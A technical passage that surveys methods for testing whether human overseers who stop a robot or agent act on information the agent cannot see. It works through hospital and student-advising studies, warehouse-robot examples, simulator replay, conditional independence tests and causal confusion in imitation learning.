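Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. It leaves out others a doctor might ask about, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

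The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, which they defined as urgent hospital treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcomes in 55% of cases. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have raised the accuracy to 79%. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them.

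The researchers then paired patients by the nine facts and ran ExpertTest with 1,000 reshuffled datasets:

| Pairs | p-value | Swaps that raise the loss | Swaps that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 5 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.003 | 12 | 1 |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 21 | 2 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 42 | 2 |
| 1,808 | below 0.001 | 66 | 4 |

The first row is easy to check by hand, because only six pairs can change the loss. The reshuffled loss is lower than the real one only if the coin swaps the one pair that lowers it and none of the other five, which has probability 1/64. The two losses are equal with probability 6/64. Counting half the ties gives 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.0625, close to the reported 0.061.

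The rows with 500 and 1,000 pairs are the most convincing because the two patients in every pair are identical on the nine facts, while in the last row the patients in 265 pairs differ on at least one. Those two rows are strong evidence that the doctors' decisions carried information about outcomes beyond the nine facts. This information may still have been in the patients' electronic records, so the result does not show that it was hidden from every possible algorithm. For the same reason, a tester with an intervention log has to pair moments on everything the agent received.

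The definition of an adverse outcome could also account for part of the result. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as an adverse outcome, but a patient at home with the same bleeding counted only if they died or returned to the same hospital system. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and because the researchers could see readmissions. But their test assumes that the human decision doesn't affect the outcome, which they call an important limitation.

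### The advising study

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to decisions that are meant to change the outcome. It used data from a trial at Georgia State University that assigned 517 students to ordinary advising and 520 to a programme in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students and recorded which of 20 types of intervention they had made. Removing students with missing data left 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

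The researchers paired students with similar background data and swapped their records of whether an adviser had made a given intervention that term. The main outcomes were a grade average of at least 3.5 in the same term and enrolment in the next. Advisers often step in when a student is already in trouble, so an intervention can help and still be associated with poor results. They therefore tested for both positive and negative associations.

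Five types of intervention were significant at the 5% level:

| Intervention | Outcome | Association | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | High grades | Positive | 0.040 |
| Tell the student to make an appointment | High grades | Negative | 0.040 |
| Tell the student to correct their schedule | High grades | Negative | 0.050 |
| Discuss problems with progress | High grades | Negative | 0.050 |
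| Recommend a schedule | Enrolment next term | Positive | 0.040 |

These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data. From this, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the interventions were potentially "expertly targeted", meaning that advisers chose them using information the software lacked, which made them more effective.

With 20 interventions and two directions, the researchers tested 40 hypotheses for each outcome. They also tested whether first-year interventions predicted enrolment and graduation after four years, and found nothing significant. That makes 160 hypotheses in the main analysis, and the checks that used other grade thresholds and groups of students added many more.

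They corrected each set of 40 with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. They did not correct across the sets. The published figures imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.001 to 0.005 for the five interventions. If we apply the procedure to all 160 hypotheses, the lowest corrected p-value is about 0.08 and none of the five is significant. If we apply it to only the 80 hypotheses about term outcomes, at most two are significant.

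The result for enrolment is particularly fragile. The researchers list 24 swaps that would weaken the association and 8 that would strengthen it. Calculating the p-value from these counts, as for the six pairs of patients above, gives 0.0023, or 0.09 after correction for 40 tests. The published 0.040 comes from 1,000 random reshuffles of the data, which happened to produce the lowest possible p-value. When the researchers left out students assigned to one adviser with unreliable records, the corrected p-value rose to 0.16, but the four results for grades remained significant.

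The researchers paired students on the current term and on data from when they started university, such as school grades and test scores. They did not use grades from earlier university terms, although the records included them. A student with poor grades last term is more likely to hear about problems with their progress and to get poor grades again. An algorithm could have predicted both from last term's grades, so the association between them need not involve anything hidden from the algorithm.

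The 800 pairs in the grade tests also came from only 424 students. Since background data do not change, the same two students could be paired in more than one term. ExpertTest treats these pairs as independent, which can make the p-values too low. Neighbouring moments from one episode in a robot's log would cause the same problem, which the tester can avoid by using only one moment per episode.

### Why an association is not proof of hidden knowledge

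Even a study with none of these weaknesses could not have shown from such data alone that the advisers used hidden information. Schechtman and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that produce identical data. One version of their example, with a cue that is present half the time, is as follows:

- **With a hidden cue.** The person always acts when the cue is present and acts half the time when it is absent. The outcome is never good without action. With action, it is always good if the cue is present and good half the time if it is absent.
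- **Without a hidden cue.** The person acts at random in three-quarters of cases. The outcome is never good without action, and action succeeds five times out of six.

| | With a hidden cue | Without a hidden cue |
|---|---|---|
| No action, bad outcome | 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Action, good outcome | 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 62.5% | 3/4 × 5/6 = 62.5% |
| Action, bad outcome | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5% | 3/4 × 1/6 = 12.5% |

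The person in the first situation knows when action will work best, and the person in the second knows nothing. No test that uses only actions and outcomes can distinguish the two situations, even with unlimited data. Schechtman and colleagues show that an association implies only that the action affected the outcome, that the person used hidden information, or both.

In the advising programme, it is realistic to explain the relationship by the interventions' effect on outcomes. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher than those with ordinary advising. Students were assigned to the programme at random, but advisers chose who got which intervention, so the trial cannot show how much any single type of intervention contributed.

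The researchers also read 1,594 comments that advisers had written about meetings. Some described circumstances that would be hard to find in a database, such as a health condition that meant a student needed classrooms close together. Others suggested a different explanation, which is that students often asked for help with next term's schedule and were probably going to enrol anyway. Schechtman and colleagues call such requests nuisance confounders and distinguish them from information that advisers use to target their help, though they say the distinction is a matter of judgement. It doesn't matter for a learning agent, because a request missing from its data would bias its estimates just as much as a missing expert insight would.

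The problem is especially serious for safety interventions, which people make to prevent harm. Suppose that, on a clear path in the warehouse, driving on leads to harm with probability 0.50 if the alarm sounds and 0.01 if it does not, and that stopping the robot always prevents harm. The log then contains no harm after stops and harm after 1.3% of the other moments. If the telephone replaces the alarm, and forklifts approach just as often without anyone noticing, the log again contains no harm after stops, and harm after 3.5% of the other moments. Given enough data, ExpertTest would find an association in both cases, because stopping the robot prevents harm whatever the reason for the stop.

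The association can also disappear when the overseer does have hidden knowledge, if the protection the interventions provide offsets the danger that prompted them. Schechtman and colleagues consider exact cancellation quite rare. But an overseer tries to bring a dangerous situation back to normal, which makes near cancellation more likely, and a test with limited data would miss an association close to zero. In the warehouse with the alarm, the two groups would have equal harm rates if a stop prevented 96.4% of the harm instead of all of it.

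### Replaying the blocked action

One way to avoid this problem is to find out what would have happened without the overseer's intervention. In a simulator, the tester can restore the situation just before each decision, let the robot carry out its proposed action without intervention, and record whether harm follows within a fixed time. The overseer's intervention therefore cannot affect this outcome.

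In 10,000 warehouse moments, 8,000 have a clear path. Using the same probabilities of harm as above, replaying all 8,000 would give these results on average:

| | Overseer stopped the robot | Overseer let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Moments with an alarm | 360 | 40 |
| Moments without an alarm | 152 | 7,448 |
| Harm on replay | 360 × 0.50 + 152 × 0.01 = 182 | 40 × 0.50 + 7,448 × 0.01 = 94 |
| Harm rate | 35% | 1.3% |

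The robot's observation is the same in all 8,000 moments, but harm is about 28 times as frequent in the moments when the overseer stepped in as in the rest. If the interventions depended on the telephone instead of the alarm, the harm rate would be 3.5% whether or not the overseer stepped in.

ExpertTest shows the same contrast. If the overseer hears the alarm, about 42 swaps among 1,000 random pairs of clear-path moments would raise the loss and one would lower it. If the overseer hears the telephone instead, about four would raise it and about four would lower it. The rest of the log is identical in the two cases, so only the replayed outcome distinguishes them.

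The replay has to include the danger that the robot could not sense. If the tester rebuilds each scene from the robot's camera alone, the simulated warehouse contains no hidden forklift, and harm follows 1% of moments in both groups. Adding forklifts at random doesn't help, because they then appear as often after the overseer's stops as elsewhere. The tester needs the real forklifts' actual positions at the time, for example from the warehouse's vehicle tracking. A cue that no one recorded will be missing from the replay, so finding no difference between the groups is weak evidence that the overseer had no useful hidden information.

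The tester should replay both the moments when the overseer interrupted the robot and the moments when the robot continued, even though the real outcomes of the second group are known. If the tester replayed only the interrupted moments, a simulator that exaggerates collisions would make the overseer look well informed. The tester can use the real outcomes to check the simulator. If harm followed 1.3% of uninterrupted moments in the warehouse but 6% of the same moments on replay, the tester should correct the simulator before using its results.

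The tester also has to account for later interventions. An overseer may let the robot continue and then stop it a second later, so an uneventful record does not show that the proposed action was safe. The tester should run the replay without the later stop and leave such moments out of the comparison with real outcomes.

### Withholding interventions at random

If no good simulator exists, the tester can sometimes ignore an intervention and see what the agent does. This is acceptable only where no one can get hurt and nothing of value can be damaged. For example, the robot could drive in a test area where a soft dummy replaces the forklift and an alarm sounds when the dummy is about to cross. When the overseer presses the stop button, a computer randomly either stops the robot or lets it continue.

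There are two comparisons to make, both among moments with the same observation:

- **Ignored presses and moments without a press.** The robot carries out its proposed action in both, so a difference in collisions shows that the overseer knew something about the danger.
- **Ignored presses and obeyed presses.** The choice between them is random, so a difference shows how much stopping the robot helps.

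Ignoring presses in tests with a dummy separates the two explanations that Schechtman and colleagues proved inseparable in ordinary records. If the cue is strong, this doesn't need much data. With the warehouse probabilities, 20 ignored presses on clear paths would lead to about seven collisions with the dummy. At the collision rate without a press, we would expect fewer than one.

The main weakness is that people may behave differently in a test. An overseer who finds that the button sometimes fails may press it earlier or several times. The tester should tell overseers in advance that the computer will ignore some presses, and should count only the first press in each event. If the computer ignores that press, it should keep ignoring the button until the event is over. The overseers may also become careless because they know the dummy cannot be hurt.

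A staged test covers only the cues that the tester thought to include. This is less of a problem with software agents, because a real user can supervise a web agent on a copy of a shopping site where no order goes through. The user brings their own preferences and memories, which may be hidden from the agent, so the tester doesn't have to guess them.

### Outcomes the intervention cannot affect

A tester who can neither replay nor withhold interventions can look for an outcome that is related to danger but that the overseer could not have changed. Epidemiologists call this a *negative control outcome*. In the warehouse, it could be whether a forklift was already approaching the robot's path when the overseer decided, since stopping the robot cannot change that. The tester can get this from the vehicle-tracking records.

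If the alarm sounded exactly when a forklift approached, the tracking records would show a forklift in 70% of the clear-path moments when the overseer stopped the robot and in 0.5% of the others. With the telephone instead of the alarm, they would show a forklift in 5% of the moments in each group. The tester can run ExpertTest on this outcome as usual, pairing moments by the robot's observation.

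The outcome must have a known connection to harm. An association between stops and the lunch bell would also show that the overseer reacted to something hidden, but the bell has no bearing on safety. The overseer must also be unable to affect the outcome. If the outcome is whether a forklift crosses the path in the next ten seconds, a stop could make a crossing more likely, because the forklift's driver might see the stopped robot and go ahead.

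This test can miss other kinds of hidden knowledge. For example, an overseer might stop the robot because a shelf is creaking, and the forklift records would contain nothing unusual. Testing several such outcomes is therefore worthwhile, with a correction for the number of tests.

### Comparing several sites

The three methods above need a simulator, an experiment or a suitable extra record. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) proposes a test that uses ordinary records from several sites, such as hospitals or schools. For interventions, the sites could be warehouses. The records from each site must contain the same kinds of observation, decision and outcome.

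The test compares the decision at one moment with the outcome at another moment at the same site. If *i* and *j* are two such moments, there is no hidden confounding when:

*Iⱼ* ⟂ *Yᵢ* | (*Iᵢ*, *Oᵢ*, *Oⱼ*)

Once the tester has accounted for the observations at moments *i* and *j* and the decision at *i*, the decision at *j* should not help predict the outcome at *i*. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, this independence fails if and only if there is hidden confounding. The test allows interventions to change outcomes, because it holds the decision at *i* fixed and a stop at *j* should not affect the outcome at *i*. This requires the two moments to be far enough apart, for example on different days, since stopping a robot can affect where it is a few seconds later.

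As an example, take two warehouses that differ only in how often the forklift alarm sounds. On clear paths, the rates would be:

| | Quiet site | Busy site |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2% | 10% |
| Overseer stops the robot | 3.8% | 10.8% |
| Harm when the robot continues | 1.1% | 1.5% |

A stop at one moment makes it more likely that the data come from the busy site, where uninterrupted driving is also more dangerous. The stop therefore helps predict harm at another moment, which reveals the confounding. If a telephone caused the extra stops, we would not expect more harm at sites with more calls. The difference between 1.1% and 1.5% is small because the overseers at both sites prevent most of the harm from forklifts, so a tester would need a large log from each site to detect it.

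Two sites are also too few in practice. The busier site could have more telephone calls and more accidents by coincidence, and only more sites would show whether calls and accidents tend to go together. Karlsson and Krijthe tested their procedure on simulated data and on data that combined real background information with simulated relationships. It was correct in most cases, particularly when hidden confounding caused a large bias.

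Karlsson and Krijthe point out that a simpler approach, estimating an intervention's effect at each site and treating any difference as a sign of hidden confounding, works only if the true effect is the same everywhere. Stopping the robot probably prevents more harm in a warehouse with heavy forklifts than in one with hand-pushed carts, even if the overseers have no hidden information.

Their own test depends on the different assumption that the parts of the process vary independently from site to site. How readily overseers step in must not be linked to how dangerous the site is. A company might break this assumption by sending its most cautious overseers to its most dangerous warehouses. Sites with more stops would then have more harm even if every overseer saw only the robot's video feed, and the test would raise a false alarm. Assigning overseers to sites at random would prevent this.

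## Checking that the test could have found a hidden cue

If the tests described so far find no hidden cue in a warehouse log, the overseer may have reacted only to things the robot could see. But the log may also have been too short, or the models too poor, to reveal a hidden cue. A negative result is weak evidence until the tester has shown that the same procedure detects a cue of known strength.

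Laboratory scientists face the same problem. In *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. For comparison, the researchers treat some bacteria with an antibiotic that always prevents biofilm (a *positive control*) and leave others untreated (a *negative control*). If biofilm forms despite the antibiotic, or doesn't form in the untreated bacteria, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

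### Hiding a known cause

For a positive control, the tester removes something that clearly drives interventions from the observation and treats it as a candidate cue. Clutter is the obvious choice in the warehouse. Without it, the intervention model can only predict an 11.7% chance of intervention at every moment. The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which checks whether the residuals of the intervention and the cue vary together, should then detect clutter. The average product of the residuals is 0.20 × 0.80 × (0.330 − 0.064) = 0.043, slightly more than the 0.039 for the alarm. If the test misses clutter, then failing to find an alarm is no evidence that the overseer ignored one.

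The tester has to remove every trace of the variable from the observations and repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the models. For example, if the tester hides clutter but the robot slows down in clutter and its speed stays in the observation, the model can recover much of the hidden information from the speed.

Clutter is present in 20% of moments, so detecting it doesn't prove that the test can find a rarer cue. To check whether it can, the tester can plant an artificial one. For example, the tester marks a random 1% of moments as containing an imaginary bell and changes the recorded decision to a stop in half of them. The tester repeats this a few hundred times with new random choices. The share of repetitions in which the test detects the bell is the test's *power* for a cue of that strength.

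The comparison with feed-only raters needs a positive control too. The tester can cover the part of the video that shows the clutter and check that the raters no longer reproduce the overseer's stops.

### Noise columns and shuffled labels

The simplest negative control is a column of random noise in place of the candidate cue. At the 5% level, the test should give a significant result for about 5% of such columns, so the tester needs to try many of them. Each noise value should last as long as the real cue does. If the alarm sounds for ten seconds at a time, the noise should come in random ten-second blocks. With fresh noise in every row, the test can pass this control even if it wrongly treats neighbouring rows as independent.

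Another negative control is to shuffle the intervention labels across the whole log and refit the model. The refitted model should then score no better than the base rate on the test data. If it does, information about the test labels has probably leaked into training.

Both controls can miss errors that the two models share. Suppose the candidate cue is whether the robot is in aisle 3, which accounts for 10% of clear-path moments and 30% of cluttered ones. The overseer reacts to clutter but not to the aisle. Both models underestimate the effect of clutter:

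| | True rate, clear | Predicted, clear | True rate, cluttered | Predicted, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 6.4% | 9.1% | 33% | 22.4% |
| Aisle 3 | 10% | 12% | 30% | 22% |

The average product of the residuals should be zero, but these errors make it:

0.80 × (−0.027 × −0.02) + 0.20 × (0.106 × 0.08) = 0.0021

With 1,000 independent moments, the GCM's test statistic *T* would average about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.96. With 100,000 moments it would average about 5.6, so a false alarm would be almost certain. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a broader family of tests, showing that the false-alarm rate rises towards 100% if the models' errors stay the same while the test sample grows.

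The tester can detect this problem by shuffling the interventions only among moments with the same kind of path, much as ExpertTest swaps decisions between similar cases. This preserves both models' errors but removes any direct link between the aisle and the stops. *T* would still average about 5.6, so the tester would know that the models are at fault. A noise column would not reveal the problem, because the observation does not predict noise and the second model therefore has little room for error.

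Epidemiologists follow a similar principle. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* requires a control to be subject to the same unmeasured confounding as the variable of interest. It also notes that passing such a control does not prove the analysis is sound, since two opposing biases can cancel out.

### What RCIT computes

The *randomised conditional independence test*, or RCIT, looks for more kinds of dependence than the GCM. Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, designed it as a fast approximation of an older test called KCIT. To test whether *X* and *Y* are related once *Z* is known, RCIT goes through these steps:

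1. Turn the variables into wave-shaped features of the form √2 cos(*w*·*x* + *b*), with random frequencies *w* and shifts *b*. Strobl and colleagues used five features for *X* and *Z* combined, five for *Y* and 25 for *Z*.
2. Predict the first two sets of features from those of *Z*, using a form of linear regression, and keep the residuals.
3. Calculate the covariance between each residual in the first set and each in the second, which gives 25 numbers.
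4. Square these numbers, add them up and multiply by the number of rows.
5. Compare the result with its distribution under the null hypothesis, which is a weighted sum of squared normal variables with weights estimated from the data.

Because the first set of features combines *X* with *Z*, RCIT can in principle detect a cue whose effect changes direction, such as the horn that the GCM misses.

Strobl and colleagues also offer a simpler version, RCoT, which leaves *Z* out of the first set. They recommend it when *Z* contains four or more variables, because its null distribution is easier to estimate. But if the intervention and the cue are both yes-or-no variables, RCoT tests essentially the same average as the GCM, so it also misses the horn. Strobl and colleagues construct a similar case with exact cancellation, but they expect such cases to be rare in practice.

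Their experiments include a good example of shuffling. They gave *X* and *Y* a small hidden common cause and added up to ten irrelevant variables to *Z*. KCIT seemed to detect the hidden cause more easily with more irrelevant variables, which made no sense. When they shuffled *X*, the distribution of KCIT's p-values was increasingly wrong as they added variables, so its apparent gain in power came from poor calibration.

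A tester also has to check the software. *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the version of RCIT in the causal-learn package does not directly support discrete variables, such as a yes-or-no intervention. According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), kernel test results can also depend on the number of random features and other settings. The tester should use the same settings for the controls as for the real test.

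### Hiding one dimension at a time in Hopper

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, used RCIT to check that they had created hidden confounding on purpose. They worked with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers, including joint angles and speeds. Their data contained 2,997,774 steps by policies at three levels of skill. The researchers hid one number at a time and tested two links:

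- **Link to the action.** Is the hidden number related to the action, given the other ten numbers?
- **Link to the next state.** Is the hidden number related to the next values of the other ten, given their current values and the action?

Hidden confounding requires both links, and RCIT rejected independence in both tests for all 11 dimensions. When the researchers used random noise as the hidden dimension instead, the test statistic was much smaller than for any real dimension.

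This positive control is convincing evidence that RCIT can detect a hidden variable when data are plentiful, but it doesn't show how RCIT would perform on a small intervention log. Juliani and colleagues do not report how many rows they used in each test, and the RCIT statistic tends to grow with the number of rows whenever there is any dependence. A tester could repeat the experiment on random samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 rows and record how often RCIT detects the hidden variable.

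The noise comparison is also an easy check, because noise is unrelated to the other dimensions. All the tests conditioned on at least ten variables, and in Strobl and colleagues' simulations RCoT was better calibrated than RCIT with that many. Poor calibration is unlikely to explain all the results, given the gap between the real dimensions and the noise, but shuffling among similar states would be a stricter check.

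Although every dimension passed both tests, hiding some of them hardly affected learning. An agent that saw the full state scored about 3,500. The average score was 1,450 without the thigh angle, but 3,283 without the lower leg joint angle. A significant result therefore does not show that the hidden variable is important to the learner.

In a different task with a robot hand, the researchers hid the distance between a ball and its target along one axis. They note that the agent could still infer this distance from other observations. Such a variable makes a poor positive control, because a test that finds no hidden cue may be correct.

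### How many moments the warehouse test needs

Suppose the warehouse log includes a recording of the alarm, and the tester uses it as the candidate cue for the GCM. The product of the residuals has mean *ρ* = 0.039 and standard deviation *σ* = 0.176. Shah and Peters show that, with accurate models and a large sample of *n* independent moments, *T* is approximately normal with mean √*n* × *ρ* / *σ* and standard deviation 1.

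At the 5% level, the test detects the alarm if *T* exceeds 1.96. For this to happen 80% of the time, the mean of *T* has to be 0.84 higher than the threshold, so:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *ρ*)² = (2.80 × 0.176 / 0.039)² ≈ 160

On average, only eight of these 160 moments would contain an alarm, and about 4% of such samples would contain three or fewer. The normal approximation is therefore rough. A safer check is to simulate the log many times with the assumed probabilities, run the whole procedure on each simulated log and count how often it detects the alarm. The simulation also accounts for errors in the fitted models, which the formula leaves out.

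The number of alarms matters more than the total number of moments. If the alarm sounded in only 0.5% of moments and had the same effect on the overseer, the formula would give about 1,800 moments, about nine of them with an alarm.

Rows from the same alarm do not count as independent. A 15-minute session recorded at five rows a second has 4,500 rows, but if each alarm lasts ten seconds, or 50 rows, the 225 rows with an alarm come from only four or five separate alarms. The tester would need about 27 minutes of recording to expect eight alarms.

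### Why no test is safe in every case

The sample-size formula assumes that the two models predict well. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when the observation is continuous, because Shah and Peters proved that no test can limit false alarms in every case and still have useful power. Their result holds at every sample size, even if the intervention and the cue are both yes-or-no. It doesn't apply if the observation has only a few possible values, such as clear and cluttered, because the tester can test each value separately.

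The proof works by hiding the cue inside the observation. Suppose the robot's camera records brightness as a continuous number, and someone writes the alarm's state into the thirtieth decimal place of one pixel. The log is almost unchanged, but the observation now contains the alarm's state, so the null hypothesis is true. A test that detected the alarm in the original log will almost certainly give the same result on the new one, where it is a false positive.

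A real camera is unlikely to behave like this, and He and colleagues attribute these tests' frequent failures in practice to errors in the fitted models rather than to such contrived cases. If the true averages were known, a test could limit false alarms and still detect any dependence with enough data.

He and colleagues also found that adjusting a test to increase its power can cause more false alarms, because the adjustment may pick up the models' errors. In one simulation, the false-alarm rate rose sharply at some settings when the models had 200 training examples, but stayed under control with 1,000. A tester who adjusts the test until it passes the positive control should therefore rerun the negative controls.

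### Reporting a negative result

A report that says only "no hidden cue found" leaves out how large a cue the test could have missed. The tester should state the smallest cue that the test had a good chance of detecting. For a cue present in 5% of warehouse moments, the same formula gives these values at 80% power:

| Independent moments | Smallest detectable rise in the probability of a stop |
|---|---|
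| 500 | 32 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 |

The table assumes that the cue has the same effect on clear and cluttered paths and that the overall stop rates stay at 6.4% and 33%. The tester should confirm the relevant value by planting a cue of that size in the real log, and report the control results alongside it.

How weak a cue the test must be able to detect depends on the possible harm. With 1,000 moments, the test would probably miss a cue that raises the probability of a stop by 10 percentage points, and it could easily miss a much stronger cue that occurs only a few times a month. If such a cue could signal a serious collision, the tester needs a longer log or a staged test in which the danger occurs more often. These figures apply only to recorded cues, so a negative result for the alarm doesn't rule out a creaking shelf as a cue.

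## Probing a learned model for spurious features

A model can predict interventions well on held-out data and still depend on a *spurious feature*, an observed feature that goes along with the interventions without being the reason for them. In the warehouse, suppose the robot's camera shows the loading door in 10% of moments, and 90% of the forklift alarms sound in those moments because forklifts come in there. The overseer reacts to the alarm and to clutter, as before, and ignores the door. On a clear path, the overseer would stop the robot at these rates:

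- Door in view: 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.416, or 42%.
- Door not in view: 0.0056 × 0.90 + 0.9944 × 0.02 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The average is still 6.4%. Using the door lowers the best possible log loss from 0.317 to 0.262, so a model that relies on it scores better on every held-out shift, even though the door is not the reason for the stops.

### Removing a feature and retraining

To check for this, the tester can remove the door from every training and test image, train a new model and compare the scores. Here the log loss goes back up to 0.317. This is a warning sign, because the overseer has no reason to stop a robot for a door. A higher loss alone doesn't show that a feature is spurious, since removing the clutter would also make the predictions worse, and clutter is a real reason to stop the robot. The tester should therefore list in advance what the overseer could plausibly be reacting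 to, preferably after asking the overseer.

The tester has to remove every trace of the feature, as with the clutter hidden for a positive control. If the floor in front of the door has yellow markings, a model retrained without the door can use them and still score 0.262.

If the tester uses a grey patch to cover the door in an image, the patch appears where the door was and predicts the alarm equally well. To prevent this, the tester can add patches of the same shape, in the same positions, to the images without a door.

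### Editing one feature

The tester can also keep the trained model and change one thing in its input. If erasing the door from an image of a clear path lowers the predicted probability of a stop from 42% to 2.5%, the model depends on the door. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) expresses the ideal for a robot policy as follows, where *u* is the feature that should determine the action *a*, and *v* is the shortcut:

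P(*a* | *u*, *v*) = P(*a* | *u*)

The test can also show that the model has missed a real reason for human intervention, as when the tester adds clutter to an image and the prediction hardly changes.

An unrealistic edit can mislead the tester because flaws in the edit may themselves change the prediction. For example, a badly erased door leaves a smudge unlike anything in the training data. As a control, the tester can erase an equally large patch of blank wall. The tester can also put the door back with the same editing tool and check that the prediction returns to its original value. *RATE* (2024), a paper on a method for measuring how an attribute of a text affects a reward model, mentions a similar check, rewriting the rewritten texts.

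*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a test of a learned reward for language-model answers. For each type of task, the researchers took 100 correct answers and used a fixed rule to make each one wrong with as small a change as possible, such as replacing "equal" with "not equal" in a program. They also added a harmless comment to both versions, which shows how much an irrelevant edit can change the reward. The error lowered the reward more than the comment did in every type of task, and the correct version got the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons.

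Edits made by a language model need to be checked. *DynaCF* (2026) discards an edited answer if it is empty, is identical to the original, or shares too few words with it. For some tasks, it also discards an answer if the numbers have changed. If no valid edit remains, the method treats the example as showing no sensitivity to the shortcut. That is reasonable for weighting training examples, but a tester should record the example as untested.

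### Comparing models with and without history

The best-known example of a misleading input comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating a person, from images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking accurately from the light, but when it drives, it brakes only if the light is already on. A network trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better, because it has to learn from the pedestrians in front of the car. De Haan and colleagues call this problem *causal misidentification*, and many later papers call it *causal confusion*.

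Besides the brake-light thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling the one-legged robot Hopper, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from programs already trained on the tasks. In one version of each task, the learner also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the comparison version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen was left unchanged.

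In the comparison version, which lacked the previous action, the learner's scores approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the previous action added, the learner either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. The error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero in both versions. In Pong, it was lower with the previous action, although the agent played worse.

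De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

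Perplexity cannot be below 1, so the first row probably shows the training loss. The results also varied a lot, with 6.49 ± 5.72 collisions. Still, the network that predicted the demonstrations better drove worse on all three measures.

The warning sign is that history improves the held-out score but makes the system behave worse once it is in control. An improved score alone is no cause for concern, because history can reveal real reasons for an intervention, such as a stall. Some tasks require history, including all seven in *BPP* (2026), a study of robots that learn from long histories. On such a task, a model with history can outperform one without it and still be unsound.

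A model that only predicts interventions never takes control, so the tester has to run it in a simulator where it can stop the robot, and count needless stops and missed dangers with and without history.

### Inputs that echo the overseer's last action

The robot's own speed can be a spurious feature, like the brake light. Suppose a policy learns to imitate the overseer from a log that includes every row of each takeover. In most rows where the overseer holds the robot still, the robot's speed is already zero. The policy can learn to stay still whenever its speed is zero, so after one needless stop it may never start again.

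A model can score very well by repeating the last action. In a 15-minute log with 4,500 rows and nine ten-second takeovers (50 rows each), a rule that copies the previous row's label is wrong only at the first row of each takeover and the first row after it. It makes 18 errors, for an accuracy of 99.6%, and recognises 98% of the takeover rows, but it misses the start of all nine takeovers.

The tester should score this rule for comparison and score the model separately on the first row of each takeover. A model that barely beats the rule overall and does poorly on the first rows is probably copying. Dropping the later rows of each takeover, as when preparing the log, prevents this in an intervention model, but a policy that learns how to drive from the takeovers needs those rows.

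Some dependence on past actions is normal, because people don't change direction at every step. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) therefore compares how predictable a policy's actions are from its earlier actions with how predictable the expert's are. A ratio above 1 suggests that the policy is copying its past actions. For modern diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, the ratio was well below 1, meaning that they made too little use of their past actions. A policy with a long memory therefore does not necessarily copy itself.

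### Finding the right features by experiment

The conditional independence tests used earlier to look for hidden cues failed to separate real reasons from spurious ones when De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. They measured how much information each input shared with the current action once the previous state and action were known. By this measure, none of the three inputs looked like a cause. The two that determined the action shared 0.013 and 0.019 bits with it, and the added previous action shared 0.027.

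The method failed because the car's current position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add almost no information. It can fail for the same reason on an intervention log if the tester controls for a long history that already determines the feature under test.

They therefore searched by experiment. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random selection of inputs each time. The network also receives a list of which inputs are visible, so it can act as a separate policy for each selection. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ selections, or 16,384 for Hopper's 14 inputs.
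2. Try different selections, either by letting the policy perform the task and recording its total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in the states where the selections disagree most.
3. Fit a linear model that estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and use it to choose the next selection to try. At the end, keep the selection that this model rates best.

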